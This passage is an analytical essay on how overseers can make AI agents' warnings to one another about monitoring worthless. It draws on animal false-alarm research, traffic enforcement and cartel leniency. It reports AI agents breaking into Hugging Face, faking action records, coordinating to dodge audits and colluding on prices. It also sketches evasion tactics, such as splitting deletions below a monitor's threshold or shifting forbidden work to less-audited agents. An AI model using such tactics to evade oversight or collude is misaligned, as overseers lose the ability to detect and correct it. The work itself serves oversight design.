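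Wild drongos seem to take advantage of this. In 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target, drongos changed their call about 74% of the time, and more often if the last attempt had failed. Changing the call after a failure also made success more likely. Science News puts the improvement at more than fourfold, but the comparison covers only 60 attempts and is narrowly significant (P = 0.045).

The babblers have good reason to keep reacting if enough of the alarms are true. Animals with a drongo on watch spend less time looking out for predators and find more food. But Flower and colleagues don't give the ratio of true to false alarms, so we can't check whether the babblers are following the rule.

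An AI agent could also gain from a false alarm, particularly under group-relative scoring. Suppose a fake warning makes each of ten rivals lose 1 point. The average of the eleven agents falls by 10/11, so the caller gains about 0.91 relative to that average, even though its own score hasn't changed. Training could then strengthen false alarms, and listeners would learn to ignore warnings.

### How callers lose their audience

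Listeners can protect themselves by keeping track of who has misled them. Milius's *When ground squirrels cry badger* describes how James Hare and Brent Atkins tested this on Richardson's ground squirrels. They played one squirrel's calls while wheeling a stuffed badger towards the colony, and another squirrel's calls without the badger. By the tenth false alarm, listeners no longer became vigilant when they heard the second caller. They still reacted strongly to the first, even when the badger didn't appear.

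Australian magpies learned a similar distinction. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* reports that the birds were less vigilant by the eighth call if the calls came without a model predator than if a model accompanied them.

In a simple model, a caller with a good record can give more false alarms before a listener stops reacting. Suppose the listener treats each new caller as though it had already given one true alarm and one false one. After k false alarms in a row, the listener puts the chance that the next is true at 1/(k + 2). If it ignores alarms with less than a 0.1 chance of being true, it stops reacting after nine false alarms. If the caller had started with eight true alarms, the estimate would be 9/(k + 10), and the listener would stop reacting after 81. The squirrels' limit of about ten is close to nine, but this may be a coincidence, because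 nobody measured their f or L.

A caller that loses a listener's trust on one subject can keep it on another. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, summarise experiments they published in 1988. They repeatedly played one vervet monkey's leopard alarm to another monkey when no leopard was around. The listener soon stopped responding to that alarm but still responded strongly to the same caller's eagle alarm. However, when a vervet had learned to ignore one of a caller's two calls about rival groups, it largely ignored the other too, although the two calls sound different.

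The vervets therefore seemed to judge calls by their meaning as well as their sound. Language models can also recognise when two wordings make the same claim, so rewording a discredited warning might not restore trust in it, though listeners might still trust a warning about something else.

Siberian jays use their relationship with the caller to judge whether to trust a warning. Neighbouring jays sometimes give false hawk alarms to get at food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played hawk alarms to breeding birds that were feeding alone. One experiment compared strangers' calls with those of birds that had lived in the listener's group two to five years earlier, and another compared strangers' calls with neighbours' calls.

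| Caller | Average time before leaving the food | Average time before returning |
|---|---|---|
| Former group member (12 listeners) | 0.3 seconds | 437 seconds |
| Stranger, same experiment | 9.2 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Neighbour (28 pairs of birds) | 20.1 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Stranger, same experiment | 15.2 seconds | 132 seconds |

The strangers lived at least six kilometres away and had never deceived the listener, so the jays' caution can't come only from their own experience of each caller. Kinship made no detectable difference among the former group members, though 12 listeners may have been too few to detect one. Cunha and Griesser conclude that jays trust birds they have cooperated with.

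Their figures also allow a rough check of the threshold. They observed false alarms about every five days and perched hawks about once every 8.5 months. If neighbours also call at every hawk, only about 2% of their alarms are true. Ignoring them would make sense only if L were less than about 50 times f. That ratio seems low when hawks are the main cause of death, but a jay that ignores a call may still spot the hawk itself. The jays also didn't ignore neighbours completely, since undisturbed birds stayed at the food for about 45 seconds.

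Listeners can judge a warning by its context as well as by the caller's reputation. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, note that tufted capuchin monkeys use false alarms to distract others from food, and that listeners often ignore alarms given in those situations. Some species may not track reputations at all. In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, no measure of a caller's reliability predicted whether others responded or fled.

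### Mistakes and borrowed names on the July message board

The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also raised false alarms, but the cases METR describes look like mistakes. Some had left scripts meant to alert the board when the grader read their flag. Several set off their own scripts by touching the flag, then apologised and explained.

An apology like this can help keep a warning system going because it lets listeners stop reacting sooner. If a prompt correction halves what listeners lose by reacting to a false alarm, from 1 to 0.5, while L stays at 10, they should tolerate up to 18 false alarms for each true one, instead of nine.

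Forecasts of system resets caused more trouble. These resets returned an agent's computing environment to an earlier state and tended to come in waves. After two large waves, one agent predicted another after a similar interval. It persuaded other agents to speed up their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time. Other agents had quickly debunked an earlier forecast of this kind.

The agents could correct these forecasts because everyone could see whether a reset had happened. They couldn't check their warnings about the grader this way, because an agent that had submitted its answer couldn't come back and report what the grader had done. Ground squirrels, by contrast, can check an alarm call by looking for the badger. If listeners never learn how a warning turned out, they can go on believing it no matter how wrong it is.

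Reputation also depends on knowing who sent a message, but any agent on the board could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. Another agent worried that somebody might be doing this on purpose.

Some agents then began signing their messages. Each posted a public key under its name and signed with the matching private key, so others could check that a message came from whoever had posted the key. METR counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents posting keys by the end of that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

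A signature shows that a message comes from whoever posted the key, not that the message is true. It lets a caller build a track record, but a deceiver can escape a bad one by posting a new key under a new name, much as a drongo switches calls. Listeners would therefore need to be wary of new names, as the jays are of strangers.

### Flooding agents with decoys

An overseer could try to discredit warnings by staging decoys, or false signs of monitoring. For example, it might make a reviewer's account appear to open the agents' logs when nobody is reading them.

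Suppose every real check leaves a sign that agents can notice, and the overseer adds D decoys for each one. If callers warn about all of them, the share of true warnings is 1/(1 + D). Listeners do better to ignore the warnings when this share is below f/L, which means

**D > L/f − 1**

The table applies this with f = 1. The last column assumes that callers recognise nine decoys in ten and don't warn about them.

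| Loss if caught (L) | Warnings worth heeding if p exceeds | Decoys per real check must exceed | If callers recognise 90% of decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 999 | 9,990 |

A severe penalty therefore makes decoys less effective, because even a very unreliable warning is worth heeding. Decoys are also less effective when an agent loses little by reacting. If an agent only has to pause its cheating for a few seconds, f might be 0.1, and with L = 10 the overseer would need more than 99 decoys for each real check to make warnings not worth heeding.

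Callers may stop warning before listeners stop reacting, because each warning lowers the caller's own reward. Suppose a warning reaches ten listeners, the caller gives others' rewards a weight of 0.3, and each message lowers the caller's reward by 3. With L = 10 and four decoys for each real check, the caller sends five warnings and loses 15. Each listener avoids a loss of 10 but loses 5 by reacting to the warnings, so the ten gain 50 between them, which adds 15 to the caller's reward. With more than four decoys per real check, the caller does better to stay silent. If each message lowers the caller's reward by only 0.5, it takes eight decoys per real check to stop the caller.

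Decoys can also be useful before anyone stops listening. Each one that agents heed interrupts their misconduct, just as a real check would.

Two practical problems limit the proposal. Agents may learn to tell decoys from real checks, particularly if only the real ones lead to penalties. Their trust in warnings also won't fall unless they find out that the decoys were false. But the more openly an overseer lets decoys pass without penalties, the easier it becomes for agents to learn what decoys look like.

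A convincing decoy could also teach agents to evade a check that the overseer later wants to use. The July incident offers indirect evidence of this risk. The agents feared a search of their records that OpenAI never ran, so the search worked somewhat like an unintended decoy. It didn't make them give up cheating. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to fake some entries in small tests.

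If staging a decoy takes about as many resources as a real check, the overseer would probably do better to run more real checks at random times.

### The overseer's own credibility

Decoys could also make agents distrust the overseer. An agent that discovers that most signs of monitoring are fake has reason to discount the real ones, and perhaps also the overseer's promises, such as a promise to treat agents fairly if they report a problem. In the DeepMind run, for example, some agents dismissed the threat in their instructions because a fake proof had gone unpunished.

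Vervets that ignored a caller's leopard alarms still responded to its eagle alarms. This is weak reassurance that a language model's distrust would stay within one subject, because the model can reason that an overseer willing to fake a check might also fake a promise.

A better reply is that decoys don't have to involve a lie. The overseer could announce that it stages many of the signs, without revealing which. Decoys can still make warnings worthless when agents know the overseer uses them, because the threshold depends on the share of warnings that are true. An announcement might even work faster, because agents wouldn't have to learn that share from experience. But each decoy would deter agents much less, since they would know that any given sign was probably staged. Agents would also have to believe the announcement, so the overseer would have to make it before they caught it faking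 checks.

Researchers could measure how much decoys damage trust by giving one group of agents no decoys, a second group secret decoys and a third group announced decoys. They would then make all three groups the same honest offer, such as extra time for any agent that admits its task is impossible. If agents that had discovered the secret decoys accepted the offer less often than agents in the other groups, their distrust would have spread beyond monitoring.

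## Monitoring schedules that make a warning worthless

Besides using decoys to make many warnings false, an overseer can arrange its checks so that even true warnings don't help. A warning about a monitor is useful only if the listener learns from it when or where checks will happen, and can still act on that information.

### What a timely warning is worth

Suppose a monitor watches an agent for a share m of its working hours. Each hour of misconduct gains the agent g, and misbehaving during a watched hour costs it L. An agent with perfect warning stops for the watched hours and misbehaves in the rest, so it averages (1 − m) × g. An agent without warning can't tell the hours apart. It averages g − m × L if it always misbehaves and 0 if it never does, and it does best to choose the larger. The value of the warning is the difference:

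**V = (1 − m) × g − max(0, g − m × L)**

Take m = 0.2 and g = 2, so that a warned agent averages 1.6. If L is 5, an unwarned agent misbehaves and averages 2 − 1 = 1, so the warning is worth 0.6. If L is 15, misbehaving would average 2 − 3 = −1, so an unwarned agent behaves and earns nothing, which makes the warning worth the full 1.6.

Harsher penalties can therefore make warnings more valuable. In this case the value rises until L reaches 10, where unwarned agents start to behave, and then stays at 1.6. In the earlier example, a caller lost 3 units by warning ten listeners. With L at 5, those listeners would gain 6 units in total, and calling would be worthwhile if w, the weight the caller puts on others, exceeded 0.5. With L at 15, they would gain 16 units, and w would need to exceed only 0.19.

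The calling condition left out agents that behave well, because an accurate monitor wouldn't catch them. But an agent that behaves well only because somebody might be watching has a lot to gain from a warning, since it would let the agent misbehave without being caught.

More monitoring can also raise the value of a warning before lowering it:

| Share of time watched (m) | Value of a warning if L = 5 | Value of a warning if L = 15 |
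|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the lookout never misses a check. Suppose instead that warnings cover only half of the watched hours and listeners misbehave whenever they hear no warning. With L at 15, a listener gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and loses 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, so the warnings are worth 0.3 instead of 1.6. If warnings cover less than about 38% of the watched hours, listeners do best to behave all the time. An overseer with a severe penalty can therefore hide enough of its checks to make the remaining warnings useless.

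### Drawing the checks afterwards

The surest way to hide a check is to choose what to check after the work is done. Suppose the overseer records everything the agents do and later reads a random fifth of it. While an agent is acting, nobody knows which hours the overseer will read, so a lookout has nothing to report. The agent averages the larger of 0 and g − m × L with or without a lookout, so a live warning is worth nothing. The overseer reads as much as before, and with L at 15 the agents still do best to behave.

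This works only if the overseer makes the draw after closing the records. A list drawn up in advance could leak, which would help the agents as much as a live warning. The agents must also be unable to alter the records. Some of the July agents faked entries in small tests, and agents that can do this would benefit from knowing that an audit was coming.

The penalty also has to affect whatever produced the behaviour. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that developers can easily copy, modify or restart an agent, which makes it hard to hold an agent accountable for its past behaviour. This is less of a problem during training, because the overseer can finish its audit and include the penalty in the score before the agent is updated. After release, a penalty can't affect an agent whose run has already ended.

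Reading very few records takes less work but can miss all the misconduct in a training batch, however heavy the penalty. Reading 1% of records with a penalty of 300 gives the same average loss as reading 20% with a penalty of 15. But if a batch contains 30 attempts with misconduct, a 1% audit has a 74% chance of missing all of them, and the update would then strengthen the misconduct. A 20% audit has about a 0.1% chance of missing them all.

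Agents could still benefit from telling one another how much the overseer reads. Suppose L is 10 and an agent behaves because it believes the overseer reads 30% of records. If it learns that the true share is 10%, it can misbehave and gain 2 − 1 = 1 on average, so the message is worth 1. An overseer can remove this value by publishing the true share, if that share is high enough to deter misbehavior.

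Warnings about what an audit looks for are harder to remove. The July agents feared a later search of their records, though OpenAI never ran one. They warned newcomers about the text the search would look for, not about when it would happen. An overseer could make such warnings less useful by varying what it looks for and deciding what that will be only after the records are closed.

### Four schedules compared

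The table compares four schedules for an overseer with g = 2 and L = 15. The constant monitor watches all the time, and the other three each watch a fifth of the time.

| Schedule | What an agent does without a lookout | Value of a live warning | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant live checking | Behaves | 0 | Five times as much to read |
| Live checks at announced hours | Misbehaves 80% of the time | 0 | Agents know when to stop |
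| Live checks at random hours | Behaves | 1.6 | A good lookout undoes the deterrence |
| Random draw from stored records | Behaves | 0 | The harm has already happened |

Announcing the monitoring hours makes warnings worthless because every agent already knows what a lookout would tell it. This doesn't help the overseer, so an overseer shouldn't judge a schedule by how few warnings its agents send.

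Economists who study audits have similarly found that random audits beat predictable ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do, according to a summary by the Cato Institute (2022). In some studies, random audits are best even when monitoring costs nothing. The institute also cautions against judging enforcement by its immediate results, since people may need time to find a way round it. An overseer that tests a new schedule for a day could likewise judge it too early.

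*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends random audits for AI agents too, so that they can't behave well only when they expect scrutiny. An auditor could also replay an episode with some of the communication removed to see whether the agents still coordinate. Both proposals are untested. The paper also warns that recording and analysing every interaction in a large system can produce more data than auditors can handle, a problem that is worst under constant checking.

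### When announcing the checks works better

Random checks deter nobody if they are too infrequent. With the penalty L at 5, checking every agent a fifth of the time makes the average penalty 1. Misconduct gains 2, so all the agents misbehave. To deter an agent, the overseer would have to check it more than 40% of the time, and it has enough resources to do this for nearly half of them. If it tells those agents it is focusing on them, they will behave, and total misconduct will fall by almost half with no extra checks.

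*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) makes this argument with an imagined population of 100. Fifty people obey the law whatever the police do, and the other 50 offend unless they are sure of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain of being caught, and 50 people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check only the 50 people with brown eyes, only the blue-eyed would-be criminals offend. Assuming that eye colour has nothing to do with criminality, the number of crimes falls to 25.

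Eeckhout and colleagues prove that a police force trying to minimise crime never needs more than two levels of checking, whatever the mix of temptations in the population. Sometimes one level for everybody is best, as in the example with L at 15, where a 20% checking rate already deters every agent.

The researchers applied the theory to speed checks that police in the Belgian province of East Flanders announced in advance. The data covered 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets between 2000 and 2003. Because the announced checks rotated fairly mechanically between roads, they could compare drivers inside and outside the checks to estimate how much the checks deterred speeding. They concluded that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement would have been close to its cost. An AI overseer could likewise compare tasks it announces it will check heavily with similar tasks it won't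 check heavily.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes the related argument that the best exam rules depend on how hard it is to learn and to monitor learning. For students who find learning very hard, a test that could cover anything offers too little reward for studying any one topic, so the school should announce exactly what will be on it. Similarly, for agents, announcing the monitoring helps when the temptation is large compared with the average penalty.

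In these cases the overseer announces which groups it will check heavily, but it can still keep the individual checks unpredictable. If it checks the chosen agents live 40% of the time, a warning about the exact hours is worth 1.2 to each of them, as in the table above. If it instead checks a random 40% of their records afterwards (or slightly more, to be sure of deterring them), a live warning is worth nothing.

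The brown-eyed citizens also can't change their eye colour, whereas agents might find it much easier to switch groups. If the overseer announces that it will audit coding tasks closely and writing tasks hardly at all, an agent with a coding task could ask an agent with a writing task to do the forbidden part. A shared message board would make this easy.

Drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan could similarly escape checks by taking another road. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* describes an experiment in which police ran unannounced checks and randomised their frequency and location, which made it hard for drivers to learn which routes were safe. Night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%. Together with the Belgian case, this suggests concentrating checks on announced groups when offenders can't move between them, and spreading checks unpredictably otherwise.

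### Tip-offs among drivers and miners

Drivers near speed cameras behave much like the perfectly warned agent. *Discovering Speed Changes of Vehicles from Audio Data* describes more than 6,000 drivers passing 50 cameras in Poland, many with navigation apps that warned them. Where the limit was 50 km/h, they typically drove at 90–95 km/h a kilometre before the camera. They braked sharply about 450 metres away and kept to the limit only for the 100 metres on either side of the camera. The apps probably contributed, but drivers who know a road can anticipate a fixed camera without an app.

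According to Carsales' *A quarter of Aussie drivers are dobbing in speed cameras* (2026), one in four Australian drivers regularly warn others about cameras or police, and 66% know that flashing their headlights to do so could be illegal. The drivers giving and receiving these warnings are usually unrelated and won't meet again, so neither kinship nor an expected favour explains much of this behaviour. An overseer that relied on removing agents' motives for warning each other might therefore miss some motives, but it could make the warnings useless without knowing why agents give them.

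The effect of these warnings on behaviour is less clear. *Police location pages and groups on Facebook* (Mills, Truelove and colleagues, 2022) surveyed drug users who drive in Queensland, Australia. Of the 219 who used Facebook pages that share police locations, 43% did so to avoid roadside drug tests. But users and non-users of the pages didn't differ in drug driving or in how likely they thought they were to be caught. A later study by Mills and Truelove, *Is drug driving more common*, concluded that the pages may help people drug-drive with less risk of detection. Surveys like these can't show whether the pages encourage drug driving or attract people who already do it.

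Even wide publicity about a check doesn't reach everyone. The Independent reports that weeks before a 24-hour speed check across Belgium, the Belgian Institute for Road Safety asked the public to suggest where to hold it. Police still caught 15,615 speeding drivers among 398,485 vehicles, or about 4%. Agents that read a shared board before each step would probably miss fewer announcements than drivers do.

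A warning can also help the overseer by reducing misconduct. In 1976, an Ohio appeals court overturned the conviction of Wallace Wason, who had flashed his headlights to warn drivers about the officer who had just ticketed him. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the court found no evidence that the other drivers had been speeding before they saw the lights. If they had been, the warning would have slowed them down. In the formula, warned agents misbehave 80% of the time whether L is 5 or 15. Unwarned agents always misbehave when L is 5, so warnings reduce misconduct, but they never misbehave when L is 15, so warnings increase it.

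Coal mines show how serious the second case can be. US law prohibits giving advance notice of mine inspections. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, and federal investigators found that staff had regularly warned people underground when inspectors arrived. Inspectors take time to travel from the gate to the coal face, so a call from the surface gave crews a chance to correct or hide hazards.

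The ban raises c, the loss to whoever gives the warning, but leaves the warning as valuable as before. Sealed instruments that recorded gas and airflow all day would reduce the warning's value, because an inspector could check the readings from before the call as well as after it.

### Telling agents about the monitoring

Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of giving AI agents more information about oversight. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games with groups of five agents, all running either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew before the agents shared it equally. One agent, the leader, could fine the others. In most versions, agents could also privately offer the leader points.

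In the attack version, one player followed a script, putting nothing into the pool and offering the leader one point every round. Half of these games had full disclosure, in which every agent saw the past contributions, the offers to the leader, whether the leader had accepted them, and the fines. The table gives the group's average earnings per round. A group that contributed nothing and paid no fines would earn 50, so the last column shows how disclosure changed the amount that cooperation added to that baseline.

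| Model | Leader's instructions | Earnings without disclosure | Earnings with disclosure | Change | Change in earnings above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Maximise own earnings | 72.2 | 61.2 | −15.2% | −49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Also maximise the group's | 66.7 | 58.5 | −12.4% | −49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Put the group first | 74.7 | 72.1 | −3.5% | −10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Maximise own earnings | 60.7 | 58.0 | −4.5% | −25% |
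| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Also maximise the group's | 60.2 | 56.5 | −6.1% | −36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Put the group first | 61.5 | 56.2 | −8.6% | −46% |

All the falls were statistically significant except the one for GPT-5.6 Luna leaders that put the group first. Without the scripted player, disclosure lowered earnings by 7.3% in one of the six combinations, raised them by 9.1% in another, and did not change them significantly in the other four.

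The two models seem to have reacted to different information. In games without disclosure or a scripted player, self-interested GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined non-contributors an average of 7.7 points if they had offered the leader nothing and 1.8 if they had offered a payment. Disclosure let every agent see that paying reduced fines, and offers rose. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents rarely offered payments, but under two of the three kinds of leader they contributed less when they could see that someone was contributing nothing.

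Baltaji and Varshney's result is a reason not to publish a record of weak enforcement, which can spread misconduct as the fake proofs did in the DeepMind run. It doesn't count against announcing a schedule, because they disclosed what the leader had already done, not when it would next check. They also disclosed the agents' contributions and the leader's decisions together, so the study can't show which disclosure did more damage.

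In the other study, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The researchers measured collusion by the firms' extra profit, on a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly. Some prompts included a statement that the government was monitoring the agent's behaviour, its thoughts or both, to make sure it wasn't colluding. Each figure is an average of 20 runs.

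| Other instructions | No notice | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| The same, with a hint to collude | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| The same, with an order to collude | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Most notices made little difference or reduced collusion slightly. But among agents that had received a hint to collude, extra profit nearly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.62, when the prompt added that their thoughts were monitored.

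By the published margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few times in a thousand. That is fairly strong evidence, even though the table allows nine such comparisons. But the increase disappeared when the notice mentioned behaviour as well as thoughts, which is hard to explain if monitoring thoughts encourages collusion. This condition is worth repeating with a larger model before anyone draws conclusions from it.

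The notices also gave no schedule or penalty, so the agents didn't know m or L in the formula. Real fines had little more effect than the notices. When the researchers added another copy of the model as a "warden" that could fine the firms, the extra profit of agents told only to maximise profit fell from 0.44 to 0.39, a drop well within the margin of error.

The same paper shows a limit of checking stored records. The researchers altered the model's internal activity as it reasoned, which raised its extra profit from 0.01 to 0.78. They then asked seven language models to judge from the written reasoning whether the agent was colluding, and none tracked the change. An auditor that drew those records at random and read only the reasoning would have learned little. The prices revealed the collusion, but only because the researchers knew the competitive price.

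Neither study let agents warn one another about checks. A direct test would give groups of agents a shared board and a tempting shortcut, and assign each group one of the four schedules, with the same penalty for every group. If agents warn to help listeners avoid penalties, live warnings should be common under random live checks and rare under the other three schedules. If live warnings are equally common under all four, the agents are probably warning out of habit.

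### When the harm cannot wait

Checking stored records can deter misconduct but can't interrupt it. In the DeepMind run, the agents "solved" the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. An audit the next morning would have come too late to stop them, but the organisers could still have cancelled the credit. After the July agents broke into Hugging Face, an audit could have explained the attack but not undone it.

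Deterrence is also weakest when an agent has little to lose. Many of the July agents believed their tasks were impossible, so they would have lost almost nothing by getting a failing grade. When L is close to zero, no audit rate is high enough to deter them.

Random audits can take a while to find even repeated misconduct. If an agent misbehaves once a day and the overseer reads a random fifth of each day's records, the overseer first catches it on the fifth occasion, on average. The agent has an 11% chance of going ten days unnoticed. That delay may be acceptable if the agent is padding expense claims, but not if it is leaking passwords.

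An overseer can check irreversible actions differently from those it could undo. Suppose it can check 20 actions in every 100, and two of the 100 are irreversible, such as deleting a database or sending data outside the company. It could hold those two until a monitor approves them, then pick 18 of the other 98 at random to check afterwards. With L at 15, an agent would lose an average of 2.8 for each hidden offence and gain 2, so it would still do best to behave. A warning about timing would be worthless for both kinds of action, because the monitor always checks the irreversible ones and nobody can predict which of the others it will check.

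Agents could still gain by telling one another which actions the monitor holds. If it holds any deletion of more than 100 files, an agent could usefully tell the others to delete 99 at a time. To make that message worthless too, the overseer would have to decide which actions to hold by their total effect, adding up the small steps of every agent that could be working together.

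## Scoring and reporting rules that turn agents against warning

Unpredictable checks make a warning less useful to the agents that hear it. An agent that notices a check can stay silent, warn the others or report their misconduct, and an overseer can also change what the agent gains from each choice.

In the earlier ten-listener case, a warning gains the others 10 units in total and loses the caller 3. Suppose a report would lose the others 10 units, and let R be the reward for reporting, minus whatever reporting costs the reporter. If w is the weight the agent puts on the others' gains and losses, warning is worth 10w − 3, reporting is worth R − 10w, and silence is worth nothing. Reporting is the best choice when

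**R > 10w + max(0, 10w − 3)**

| Weight on others (w) | Value of warning | Reporting is best if R exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7 | 17 |
| 0.5 | +2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −4 | −1 |

The weight on others counts twice because an agent that values the others' success gains by warning them and loses by reporting them. An overseer that rewards agents as a team will therefore have to offer much larger rewards for reports. In the last row, an agent would report its rivals even at a small loss to itself, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

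*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* sorts the ways people fight cartels into five categories and proposes a version of each for AI agents. The table adds which part of the calling condition each would mainly change.

| Category | Version for AI agents | What it changes | Obstacles the paper names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower scores, fewer tools, exclusion | Cost of warning (c) | It may be unclear which agent or training episode is responsible, and developers can relaunch an agent under a new identity |
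| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report, or bounties | Reward for reporting (R) | False reports, retaliation, agents that take turns colluding and confessing |
| Monitoring and auditing | Stored logs, random audits | Value of a warning to listeners (q), and c | Similar models can act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Limited communication, varied models | Number of listeners (n) | Agents also lose useful cooperation |
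| Governance | Independent oversight, staged release, shutdown | Who sets the other terms | People can't review millions of interactions |

### Scoring agents against one another

Under relative performance evaluation, a worker's pay depends on how their results compare with others'. This cancels out luck that affects everyone, since a month of unusually hard tasks lowers all the results without changing the ranking. Group-relative scoring works the same way for AI models, and it makes w slightly negative when an agent's listeners are also its comparison group.

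Lazear pointed out in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) that a worker competing for a prize can get ahead by sabotaging rivals. Suppose a promotion is worth 10 units, and hiding information from a rival raises a worker's chance of getting it by 5 percentage points. Hiding the information gains the worker 0.5 units on average, which outweighs an effort equivalent to 0.3 units. If the promotion is worth only 4 units, the gain falls to 0.2 and no longer outweighs the effort. But a smaller prize also gives everyone less reason to work hard, so the best gap in pay depends on how easily workers can harm one another.

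When AI agents can report one another, they can easily do harm with false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups in which half the agents ran a model trained on bad advice and insecure code. The agents competed to market products, win chatbot users or catch fish in a shared lake, and any report removed its target for the rest of the game. In the marketing and chatbot games, the badly trained agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the others did, though nobody had trained them to misuse reports. In those two games, the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

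In the fishing game, however, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that an agent that wants more users benefits from removing any competitor, whereas an agent in the fishing game gains most by removing those that overfish. Selfish agents can therefore be reliable informers if the misconduct harms them. The DeepMind mathematics run mixed the two situations, because honest rivals and cheats both used up problems.

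An overseer can discourage warnings without a negative w by scoring agents against a fixed standard, which keeps w at 0 and gives them no reason to harm one another. To also cancel out shared luck, the overseer could compare each agent with others that attempt the same task but that the agent can't reach.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Many competition authorities promise immunity to the first cartel member to confess. In the European truck cartel, MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

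To see why this breaks trust, suppose each conspirator gains 4 units if the scheme continues. If nobody confesses, each still has a 10% chance of being fined 15 units, so staying in is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 on average. A conspirator loses 15 if somebody else confesses first. Without leniency, confessing also costs 15, so even a nervous conspirator does better to keep quiet. With leniency, the first to confess loses nothing, so a conspirator should confess if it thinks the chance that somebody else will is above 2.5/17.5 = 14%. In a group of ten, the chance reaches that level if each of the other nine independently has just a 1.7% chance of confessing.

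The economist Nathan Miller tested whether leniency works in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using 20 years of US cases from before and after a 1993 reform that strengthened the promise of immunity. Cartel discoveries rose soon after the reform and then fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones. Miller's model implies that the reform cut the rate at which cartels formed by roughly 60% and raised the rate of detection by a similar proportion. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so these figures depend on the model being right.

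*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends giving AI agents larger benefits for earlier reports. It also warns that agents may collude without any internal state that amounts to knowing it, and so have nothing to confess. For example, the pricing agents in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* kept prices high even when their prompts told them not to collude. Leniency should work better against warnings, because a warning is a message that a listener can hand over.

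An agent that confesses should also have to give up what it gained. Otherwise, agents could profit by taking turns misbehaving and reporting one another. Bounties are safer when they go to agents that never took part in the misbehavior.

The race to confess may also fail among copies of one model. An agent that expects its nine copies to decide as it does will compare everyone staying quiet, which is worth 2.5 to each, with everyone confessing at once, which loses each 13.5 on average because only one can be first. Training on individual scores could still strengthen confessing, because the training doesn't depend on this reasoning. Copies can also report one another without being offered leniency, as they did in the DeepMind run.

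### Protecting informers

An agent may keep quiet because the agents it reports could retaliate, for instance by refusing to share information with it. In rare cases, Ye and Steinhardt saw their badly trained agents threaten competitors.

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed the human version of this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). If an authority investigates only after a report, an investigation reveals that somebody informed. The target can then prevent reports by credibly threatening the likely informer. They propose making investigations depend less on reports, so that the target can't be sure whether a report prompted an investigation.

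Suppose an agent expects to lose 8 units to retaliation if the overseer investigates its colleague. If the overseer investigates after every report and never otherwise, reporting adds 8 units to the agent's expected loss. If the overseer investigates 80% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one, reporting raises the chance of an investigation by 50 percentage points and adds only 4 units. An investigation also tells the colleague less about whether the agent reported it. If half of all potential informers report, the chance that the agent did so, given an investigation, is 73% rather than 100%.

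The drawback is that the overseer ignores some true reports and investigates some agents that nobody reported. An overseer that randomly audits stored records already does some investigations without reports, so it has part of this protection. The overseer should also be careful about treating a lack of reports as evidence of good behaviour, because successful threats prevent reports too.

For pricing agents, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that protects the informer's income instead. The overseer promises to make up lost revenue for the first agent that leaves a price-fixing arrangement, but only if the others punish it by cutting their prices. If all the agents believe the promise, they should return to competitive prices without the overseer having to pay.

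### Giving agents somewhere to report

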